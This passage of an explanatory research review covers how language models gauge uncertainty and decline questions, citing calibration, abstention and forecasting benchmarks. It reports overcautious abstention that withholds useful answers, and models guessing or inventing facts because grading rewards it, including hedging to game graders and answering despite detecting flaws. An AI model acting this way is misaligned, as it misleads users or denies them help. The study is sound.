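If all five answers agreed, the entropy would be 0, and if all five differed in meaning, it would be 2.32. Counting wordings instead of meanings would give 2.32 here, the same as if all five differed in meaning. With a sample of only five answers, the measure has just seven possible values, one for each combination of group sizes. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, all five samples will agree on it about one time in three, giving an entropy of 0.

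A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a model's internal activity, the thousands of numbers it computes for each token. They record this activity on questions labelled in advance, for example as answerable or unanswerable, and look for a pattern that separates the two groups. A trained probe takes very little compute to run. But the method requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and the probe may detect an incidental pattern, such as the subject of the questions.

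### Calibration and ranking

Any of these signals can be badly calibrated, and any can fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model that states 98% for every right answer and 96% for every wrong one is overconfident, but it ranks perfectly, and a threshold of 97% would remove all its errors. A developer can find that threshold with enough labelled cases, for instance by using the conformal methods described earlier. Calibration matters most where data is sparse, because a developer with very few labelled cases has to treat the stated confidence as more or less the true probability that an answer is right.

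In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering, OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol typically stated a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. When the evidence was buried, it gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more. About 22 of those 118 were wrong, as were four of the other five. Withholding every answer below 90% would therefore have removed only 4 of about 26 errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels. It was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

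ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all older than these two. The benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions of four kinds: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that a model could hardly have seen, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model gave an answer and a probability *p* that it was right. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

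The Brier score also improves with accuracy, which can obscure how informative the confidence itself is. A model that is right on a share *a* of questions and always states *a* as its confidence scores *a*(1 − *a*). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model, was right on 82.7% of questions, so always stating 82.7% would have scored 0.143. It scored 0.103, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right on only 70.5% but scored 0.105, compared with 0.208 for always stating 70.5%. The volunteer's confidence therefore added more information than Gemini's, though this is only one person.

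On the unknowable facts, the models mostly stated 25% confidence, which is appropriate for a guess. They were right more often than that, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was also slightly underconfident on these questions. It was severely overconfident mainly on the spatial puzzles and the wording of texts, where the questions seem answerable. Models can evidently lower their stated confidence when a question is plainly unanswerable, but a doctor's question about a rare disease usually looks like any other medical question.

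Better prompts can improve calibration. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gave models a written confidence scale and told them to look for reasons they might be wrong before stating a high number. This improved calibration in every model tested when judging whether texts were faithful to their sources. It reduced accuracy mainly in models from before 2025. In newer models, stated confidence also agreed better with their judgements, although a model can be consistent in this way and still be wrong.

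### Asking a model to check itself

Self-verification is attractive because it needs no labels and only one extra question. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested it on five small open models with two sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge, which covers difficult science, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Each model chose an answer, then judged whether that answer was correct. The table compares the AUROC of this judgement with that of the average token probability, which requires no extra question.

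| Model | Questions | Average token probability | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| Qwen-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | TruthfulQA | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 |

TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 was worse than chance, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Rewording the self-verification check as an audit raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. On TruthfulQA, the probability of the whole answer was often a better signal of correctness than self-verification, and it required no second question.

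Phalod suggests that errors on ARC-Challenge may be slips of reasoning, which a model can catch by checking its answer, while errors on TruthfulQA may reflect something the model has learned wrongly. He acknowledges that two benchmarks can't establish this. If he is right, errors about rare diseases may be more like those on TruthfulQA. A model that wrongly applies a rule from a common disease to a rare one will probably apply the same rule when it checks its answer.

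A model can also assess a problem before attempting it, which can avoid a failed attempt. Yang and colleagues had small models choose between solving a problem and handing it over. They scored these choices by macro-F1, which averages how well a model identifies the problems it can solve and those it can't. A model that can solve 82% of problems and attempts all of them scores 0.45. Before reinforcement learning, six models scored between 0.42 and 0.74 across mathematics and science. The four from the Qwen family all scored between 0.42 and 0.53, so they did little better than attempting everything. Reinforcement learning raised the six models' scores to between 0.75 and 0.89 in mathematics and between 0.57 and 0.69 in science.

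Attempting the problem gives much better information than the question alone. For one model on mathematics, the best untrained method that saw only the question scored 0.57. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, semantic entropy over five answers 0.75, and agreement among five answers 0.78. The trained model scored 0.80 without attempting the problem, but its training relied on thousands of problems with answers that a computer could check, which a field with sparse data lacks.

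### Changing the evidence

Many systems give a language model passages to read instead of relying on what it learned in training. Researchers can alter a passage and see whether the model stops answering. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models this way on 1,000 questions, each with five passages. In one condition, the researchers replaced the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, and the other four passages didn't contain the right answer. Telling the models to abstain if the evidence was misleading did not work.

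Part of this failure has little to do with self-knowledge. A model can detect a false statement in a passage only if it has learned the correct fact or the passage contradicts itself. If the fact is obscure, a careful human reader would also accept the altered passage. The test is therefore hardest on subjects the model has learned least about, and there the safeguard has to come from how the passages are chosen.

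*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) tested a stricter rule than a prompt. The researchers fine-tuned several versions of each model and let the system commit to an answer only if its lowest probability across the versions was higher than the highest probability any version gave an alternative. For example, the system commits if the versions give one answer a probability of 55–80% and another 10–30%, but returns both answers if the ranges overlap, as with 40–80% and 10–45%. When the context was corrupted, the system still committed on 65–71% of multiple-choice questions, down from 87–92%. Some of those answers may have been right, since a model may know the answer without the context.

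Removing evidence can have little effect on how often a model abstains. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tested three models on language puzzles that come with worked examples, after deleting an example that the intended solution needed. The models almost never abstained, although the researchers had told them to do so when the context was insufficient. Many of the deleted examples were redundant and accuracy fell only slightly, so continuing to answer was often reasonable. But even the model that abstained most was no more likely to abstain on puzzles that had lost more information.

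*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for only two models. Abstention therefore depended far more on a model's general caution than on whether a right answer was available.

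Earlier conversation can change how often a model abstains, even when the evidence stays the same. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested this by varying the earlier messages and keeping the evidence fixed. An earlier confident statement by the assistant lowered the abstention rate of Gemma, a Google model, by 32 percentage points. A user who insisted on a claim raised the rate of gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, by 41 points but barely changed Gemma's. Pressure may not explain the whole increase, because the user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and the researchers counted saying it couldn't as an abstention. An abstention threshold set on one style of conversation could therefore fail on another.

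*Knowing When Not to Answer* measures confidence outside the language model, which only splits a scientific claim into conditions. A separate model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares each condition with the available text. The confidence for a condition is the strength of the best evidence for it minus the strength of the best evidence against it. The confidence for the whole claim is the largest absolute value among the essential conditions. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, accuracy differed little among six language models, but withholding the least confident answers cut errors substantially.

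Using the largest value can overstate confidence when a claim has more than one essential condition. Suppose a claim requires both that a drug works in adults and that it is safe in pregnancy. The text strongly supports the first condition, which gets a value of 0.95, but doesn't mention pregnancy, so the second gets 0. Under the rules for PubMedQA, the answer is "yes", with a confidence of 0.95. For "yes" answers, the smallest value would be a safer measure, because it would be 0 whenever an essential condition had no evidence.

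### Noticing a flaw and answering anyway

A model that answers an unanswerable question may have no internal signal that anything is wrong, or it may have one that doesn't affect the answer. In the second case, developers could use that signal without teaching the model anything new about its limits.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, on 1,000 mathematics problems that had no answer, for example because a needed fact was missing. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, and they did so on 18% to 52% of the problems. On the rest, they either invented the missing fact or kept reasoning until they ran out of space.

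The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. The models gave a correct "I don't know" at some point in 19% to 47% of the attempts that had ended in an invention, and in 53% to 85% of those that had run out of space. When the researchers asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models gave a correct explanation more than 80% of the time. Probes of the models' internal activity could also distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems, mostly with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

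This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Asking why a problem is unanswerable gives away that it is, and a model interrupted many times has many chances to say "I don't know". In attempts that ended in an invented answer, it said so at only 6% to 37% of interruptions, compared with 70% to 87% in attempts that ended in abstention. In most failures, the model seems to have detected the flaw only weakly or intermittently. The signal was still useful. When Liu and colleagues monitored the reasoning and intervened, one model's abstention rate on unanswerable problems rose from 21% to 74%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 70% to 67%.

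Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested whether a model's internal activity distinguishes impossible questions from answerable ones before the model writes anything. They used pairs of similar questions in mathematics and programming, one answerable and one impossible. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a model may answer 0. After removing the variation that answerable questions share, they averaged the model's activity separately over each kind of question. The difference between the two averages defines a direction in the space of possible activity. The position of a new question's activity along this direction separated impossible questions from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.94 across 11 models.

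Du and Hu then compared the recognition direction with the direction that earlier research had found to govern refusals of harmful requests. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated, and here it averaged 0.09. This low value is unsurprising, because a harmful request and an impossible sum have little in common. So Du and Hu also found the direction that separates replies that point out a flaw from replies that ignore it. Its cosine with the recognition direction was about 0.40, which suggests a partial connection. Artificially increasing a model's activity along the recognition direction made the model point out more flaws. In the combinations of model and task where this worked best, the effect was 33 to 52 percentage points larger than with random directions.

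These experiments support treating abstention separately from policy-based refusal, since training a model to refuse harmful requests does not necessarily make it decline impossible ones. They are weaker evidence about missing knowledge. A model can tell from the question alone that a cotangent is undefined or that a problem lacks a number, but a question about a rare disease doesn't indicate whether the training text covered it.

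### Names that look familiar

The best-studied signal of missing knowledge is whether the model recognises a name. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older small model. Some of the model's internal features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) are active by default and lead it to reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question mentions a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities become active and suppress the default ones. An invented name, Michael Batkin, doesn't activate the known-entity features, so the model abstains when asked which sport he plays. When the researchers activated those features artificially, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

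*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al.) found similar directions for known and unknown entities in other models. Changing a model's activity along these directions could make it refuse questions about people it knew or invent facts about people it didn't. The directions came from a model before chat training, but they also affected the chat version. Chat training had apparently linked refusal to an existing representation of whether an entity is familiar.

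The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but knows little else about it. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. It declined when asked about a less well-known researcher. Features for known entities were weakly active in Karpathy's case, and the model eventually declined when the researchers suppressed them. The account is incomplete, because activating the features for unknown names alone was not enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan.

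If larger models work in a similar way, the risk is greatest for rare things with ordinary-looking names. Helmholtz HZI's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* points out that biologists name bacteria in a rigid international format, so an invented species name looks as authentic as a real one. A rare syndrome whose name resembles that of a common one, or a new drug whose name ends like those of a well-known drug family, could seem familiar for the same reason.

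An unfamiliar question can also contain a familiar name. Tacrolimus appears in many medical texts, so a model would surely recognise it. But recognising the drug does not show whether the model knows the right dose for a transplant patient whose liver disease was absent from the training data. A developer who finds that a model always declines questions about invented drugs has therefore tested only the easier case, where the name itself is unfamiliar.

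### Forecasting questions whose answers nobody knew

A model may do well on ordinary benchmarks because it has seen the questions or similar ones in training. Forecasting tournaments avoid this by asking about events that have not happened yet. They directly test stated uncertainty, because each forecaster gives a probability and the organisers score it once the outcome is known.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs built around language models. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

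| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 94% of the time (*p* = 0.935). After a similar result in spring, Metaculus warned that this does not prove the teams are equal. The spring data, from 99 questions, were compatible with anything from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. But the improvement since mid-2025 is far too large to be chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a different benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional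 record of accurate predictions.

AI systems can now state useful probabilities about things nobody knows. This is good evidence that a language model's percentages do more than imitate human expressions of confidence. However, the evidence is about whole systems. The bot that won the spring tournament searched the news with several tools, consulted several models and combined the results of repeated runs. Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot in the summer.

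Many of the questions also suit forecasters who start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares before a certain date. Past deliveries are a good starting point for the first, and assuming that little changes in a few months helps with the second. Metaculus prompted its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price on some questions, and 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than that price. A doctor choosing a dose for the liver patient has no market price and no record of similar patients.

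Feedback matters as much as base rates. In the summer tournament, the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus could identify the best bots because hundreds of questions had been settled within months. In a field where outcomes become known slowly or never, nobody could tell which bots to trust, and developers would have no scores to learn from.

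Some expert fields provide both outcomes to check forecasts against and a base rate. A toxicologist could ask a model for the probability that a new chemical is mutagenic, run the Ames test, and know within weeks how good the forecast was. The Ames results that companies have already collected would supply a base rate. A hospital could record a model's predictions for patients with the rare liver disease before their blood results came back. But a hospital that saw two such patients a year would need more than 14 years to collect the 29 error-free answers needed to certify an error rate below 10%.

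## How often do language models decline when they should, and can training change it?

Estimating a language model's uncertainty protects a patient only if the model, or the software around it, declines to answer when the uncertainty is high. Abstention recall is the share of queries calling for abstention on which the model abstains.

### AbstentionBench and the models of 2025

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones for comparison. They took 17 of the datasets from earlier research and made the other three by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems. The questions fall into six kinds. The dog example in the table comes from the paper, and the other examples are invented.

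| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which mutation will cause the next flu pandemic? |
| False premise | Why do antibiotics cure influenza? |
| Stale | What does the newest dosing guideline recommend? (asked after the guideline changed) |
| Subjective | Is a longer life worth a painful treatment? |
| Underspecified context | A dog needs 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much should it get? |
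| Underspecified intent | How long does it take? (with no clue to what "it" is) |

An abstention can be a plain "I don't know", a request for the dog's weight or a partial answer with a warning, so the researchers had a small language model read and classify each response. This judge agreed with human readers 88% of the time, though *TIAR* (2026), a later paper that uses the same benchmark, puts the agreement at 82.3%. If the judge is right 88% of the time about both abstentions and answers, two models with true recalls of 50% and 60% would have measured recalls of 50% and 58%. The benchmark therefore shows large differences between models better than small ones.

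Results varied more between datasets than between models. Recall was almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions that leave out much of the information about the patient. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but Llama 3.1 8B was not far behind, and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama abstained about as well as the 8-billion one. When the models abstained, they were usually right to do so.

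Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that the reasoning models' abstention recall was 24% lower on average. Recall fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models gave more correct answers. When a question lacked a necessary fact, they often invented it. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but recall stayed flat on one dataset and fell on another. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer, much like the failed attempts that Liu and colleagues interrupted.

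These models are now several generations old. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six newer models that accept both images and text on 6,069 instructions to a robot. When an instruction mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, the models abstained 41.3% of the time on average. When it could have meant more than one object, as "the bottle" would if the picture showed two, they abstained 2.6% of the time. The paper suggests that longer reasoning may lead a model to construct a workaround instead of recognising that no valid action exists.

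By November 2026, some models did much better in at least one setting. *EarthRecord* (2026) gives models a set of tools and asks them about changes in the land over four decades of satellite images. Every answer field accepts "insufficient evidence", which is the right answer to 12 of the questions. Each model attempted these 12 questions three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of their 36 attempts, while Kimi K2.5 abstained in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in 5. Near-zero recall is therefore no longer universal, although 12 questions is a small sample and choosing a listed option is easier than objecting unprompted.

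### Knowing more and declining more

Most of the questions in AbstentionBench have no definite answer for anyone. Questions about a rare disease often do have one, in a journal or a specialist's memory, but the model may not have learned it. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers this kind of gap. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the original version had 6,000 questions with short, exact answers, on 42 topics that include health and law. The models can't look anything up. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. Two of the resulting scores are

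net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. It therefore answered 22% of the questions wrong (68 − 46), out of the 32% it didn't get right, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so about 59% of its replies were right and 5% wrong.

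The next table adds three models from the original version, which had easier questions. The last column gives wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers together. This is close to selective risk, except that it leaves out partly right replies.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
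| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.1, yet more than half of its answers were wrong, compared with about a quarter of Fable's. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model can't get right. A user who has received an answer needs to know how often the model's answers are wrong, which also depends on how much the model knows.

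Knowledge and willingness to decline can change separately. Accuracy rises with the facts a model has absorbed, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it is strongly correlated with size among models with published weights. Willingness to decline depends on how sure a model has to be before it answers. On the earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than its predecessor, Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). The new model gave about 1.8 percentage points more right answers and about 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score did not change. It attempted 93.4% of the questions, even though the prompt advised it to abstain when unsure.

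Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on v1.1, at 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46. At a 4% hallucination rate, it therefore got at most about 48% of the questions right and declined or only partly answered nearly all the rest. This is probably a good trade-off for a drug-information service that can pass questions to a pharmacist.

A weak model can reach a low hallucination rate by declining almost everything. On the earlier version, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. A model that gets 5 questions out of 100 right, gets 1 wrong and declines 94 has a hallucination rate of 1/95, or about 1%, although one in six of its answers is wrong.

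The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model improves. If Fable 5.1 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, its wrong answers would stay at 22% while its non-correct replies fell from 32% to 31%. Its hallucination rate would therefore rise from 69% to 71%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5% in the company's overall index, so learning these facts would slightly lower Fable's total. The net score would reflect the improvement, rising from 46 to 47.

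A single score also averages over subjects. At launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first in law, Grok 4 in health and GPT-5.1 in business. A hospital that chose the overall leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, would not have got the highest-ranked model for health questions.

### Does grading teach models to guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models guess because tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. On 1,000 questions where it has a 10% chance of being right, a model that always guesses would score about 100 points and give about 900 wrong answers, while a model that always declines would score zero. Developers who select and train models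 by such scores will end up with models that guess.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and to take away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% makes the penalty 1 point, 90% makes it 9, and 98% makes it 49. This is Chow's rule with different units, since an abstention cost of *d* corresponds to a threshold of 1 − *d*.

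AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so it rewards any answer that has a better than even chance of being right. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.1 would score 68 − 9 × 22 = −130 per 100 questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon would score about +18. A penalty of 49 suits a decision where one error is as bad as fifty abstentions, and it rewards only answers with a better than 98% chance of being right. With that penalty, both models would score far below the zero that a model would get by never answering. The models were not told to work to these stricter thresholds, and they might have declined more if they had been.

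Some evidence from training supports the argument. Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention in Tülu 3, a family of open models, at successive stages of training. Imitating good responses and learning from human preferences generally improved abstention. The last stage, which rewarded the models for answers that software could verify as correct, made it worse. The researchers suspect that such rewards affect how a model handles questions without a clear answer.

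One objection to penalties is that some guesses are useful. Artificial Analysis notes that a failed attempt may be worthwhile when a model is writing new code, where a user can run the program to see whether it works. The case for penalties is strongest when nobody can easily check the answer, such as the right dose for a patient with a rare liver disease.

Models may also not follow the rules they are given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested the wording that Kalai and colleagues proposed on open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using short factual questions. The models scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question. Adding a line to the prompt made them abstain more, but their abstention still didn't follow the stated threshold. In a separate test, two models appeared able to apply a stated probability, yet changing the threshold barely changed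 how often they abstained on the factual questions. In three model families, the larger model responded more strongly in that separate test, so frontier models may do better.

The same experiments show that the measured abstention rate can depend heavily on how replies are classified. For one model, one method counted 20% of replies as abstentions and another counted 1%. A benchmark that penalises wrong answers has to decide which replies are answers, and a model could gain points by hedging in a way that the grader counts as declining.

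Better grading also can't give a model the ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is equally confident in both on questions about a rare disease, a penalty for wrong answers can only make it answer all of those questions or none.

### Asking a model to abstain

The easiest remedy is to tell the model when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before each conversation, describing when it should not give a definite answer. This raised abstention recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without many more unnecessary abstentions. The researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying problem, because the prompt lists the kinds of question to watch for but doesn't teach the model to judge evidence.

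Instructions are also hard to tune. A hospital may want a model to answer only when it is at least 98% sure, but the experiments on stated thresholds suggest a smaller model would treat "98%" as a general request for caution. The effect can also depend on details unrelated to the threshold. In one set-up in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, adding a single line stopped abstention altogether.

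A required answer format can lead a model to give a wrong answer that it would avoid in free text. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) gave models notes from earlier work. The notes had lost important details but still contained an outdated, wrong number. Frontier models never passed on a wrong value when they could reply in free text. When the software required a number and offered no way to decline, the same models gave the outdated number 72% to 100% of the time. No model produced that number when the notes were blank, so the error came from the notes.

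Many agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) return their results through required fields like these. If a prescribing system requires a dose, a model that would have declined in conversation has to invent or copy one. Adding an explicit option to abstain cut the rate of wrong values from 57% to 0% for a Grok model but raised it from 17% to 48% for a Llama model. The Llama model's rate rose because some of its vague free-text replies had hidden a commitment to the wrong value.

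### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can instead reward a model for stating an accurate confidence and leave the decision to a threshold outside the model. Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual reward for a right answer:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)².

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the confidence the model states. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its average reward is highest, at *p*², when *q* equals *p*. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. The reward therefore favors both being right more often and stating confidence accurately.

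This incentive is weak near certainty. A confidence that differs from the true probability by *e* lowers the average reward by *e*², so a model that gives 99% when its real chance of being right is 97% loses only 0.0004. If the threshold for answering is 98%, that small error makes the system answer when it should decline. Training with this reward can therefore correct gross overconfidence much more easily than it can prepare a model for decisions that require near certainty. The training also needs questions with known answers, and a model trained on common diseases may be well calibrated only on those. The models that Kadavath and colleagues trained had a similar problem with new kinds of question.

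### Training a model to decline

Other methods train the model itself to say "I don't know". R-Tuning finds the training questions that a model gets wrong, then teaches the model to decline them. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience uses the same values in its net score. Declining at random also reduces errors, so Zhang and colleagues compared trained models with simple confidence thresholds at the same answer rate.

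At a fixed answer rate, selective risk can fall because the model gets better at choosing which questions to decline or because it answers more questions correctly. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong and has to decline 30. If 24 of those 30 are questions it would get wrong, 16 errors remain among 70 answers, for a selective risk of 23%. If training also corrects four of the remaining errors, the risk falls to 17%, although the model declines the same questions.

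Zhang and colleagues separated these two effects for TruthRL on three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three sets of general-knowledge questions. Of the questions that the TruthRL-trained models declined, the original models would have got an average of 84.3% wrong. The figure was about the same, 84.6%, when a threshold on the original model's semantic entropy determined which questions to decline, but only 59.5% with a threshold on plain token probabilities. TruthRL's advantage over the semantic-entropy threshold came from giving more right answers, not from choosing better when to abstain.

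So they tried training a model only to answer correctly, then adding a threshold based on a probe trained to estimate whether an answer is right. The table gives the average selective risk at the answer rate of the model trained to abstain.

| Abstention training method | Trained to abstain | Original model with a threshold | Model trained for accuracy, with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
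| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The threshold clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO, a newer reinforcement learning method, even without extra training. The result against TruthRL was closer. Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and their method had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its average advantage came entirely from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and it did slightly worse than TruthRL on the other two models. So teaching a model to decline has not yet been shown to beat good answers combined with a good threshold, at least in models of this size.

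A practical advantage of a threshold is that users can change it. A hospital that decides to tolerate fewer errors can raise the threshold the same day, although it would need labelled cases to support any guarantee on selective risk at the new setting. A model trained to abstain has one built-in answer rate. Adding a threshold can make it answer less often, but can't recover the answers it already withholds.

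Retraining with a different reward barely helps. If the reward for abstaining is *r* instead of 0, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. Changing *r* from 0.5 to −0.5 should therefore lower the model's threshold from 75% to 25% and make it answer much more often. For one model on the trivia questions, the answer rate rose only from 72.7% to 73.9%. The rate changed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. In the ninth, it fell from 45.5% to 38.2% when it should have risen.

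Better scoring may not produce the behaviour it rewards. Zhang and colleagues cite Che and colleagues (2026), who trace the problem to how these models learn. In the form of reinforcement learning used, a model writes several replies to each question and learns from those that score above the group's average. If every reply is "I don't know", they all get the same score, so the model receives no signal to start answering again, whatever the reward for abstaining is.

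### Whether the gains carry over to new subjects

The comparison by Zhang and colleagues covers short questions about general facts, so it provides little evidence about medicine or engineering. Their best threshold also relies on a probe trained on answers already labelled right or wrong. Training for accuracy often weakened the signals that don't need such labels, particularly in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training. A hospital with only a dozen labelled cases of a disease could not refit the probe on those cases alone. It would have to use a probe fitted on other questions, which might not work for that disease.

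Improvements in abstention don't reliably transfer even between kinds of unanswerable question. In the Tülu 3 models, the stages of training that improved abstention recall on most kinds worsened it on questions with missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the published training data seem to contain few examples of that kind. A clinician's question that omits the patient's weight or kidney test result is of this kind, so a higher average over all six kinds could hide a drop in the one that matters most to a hospital.

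Models that are more accurate in a subject aren't always better at abstaining in it, either. In AbstentionBench, models that solved more mathematics problems also abstained more often on problems with missing information, but models that were more accurate on questions about recent events abstained less often when their knowledge was out of date. To find out whether a model will decline in a new field, a developer has to test it there, with both questions it should decline and questions it should answer.

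### The cost of declining too often

When a model abstains unnecessarily, it withholds a useful answer. Most questions in *EarthRecord* are answerable, so it shows how many useful answers can be lost this way. The table covers 41 questions that require a model to recognise something in the images and map it, with three attempts at each.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 1 | 72 |
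| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61 | 5 | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 35 | 6 | 82 |
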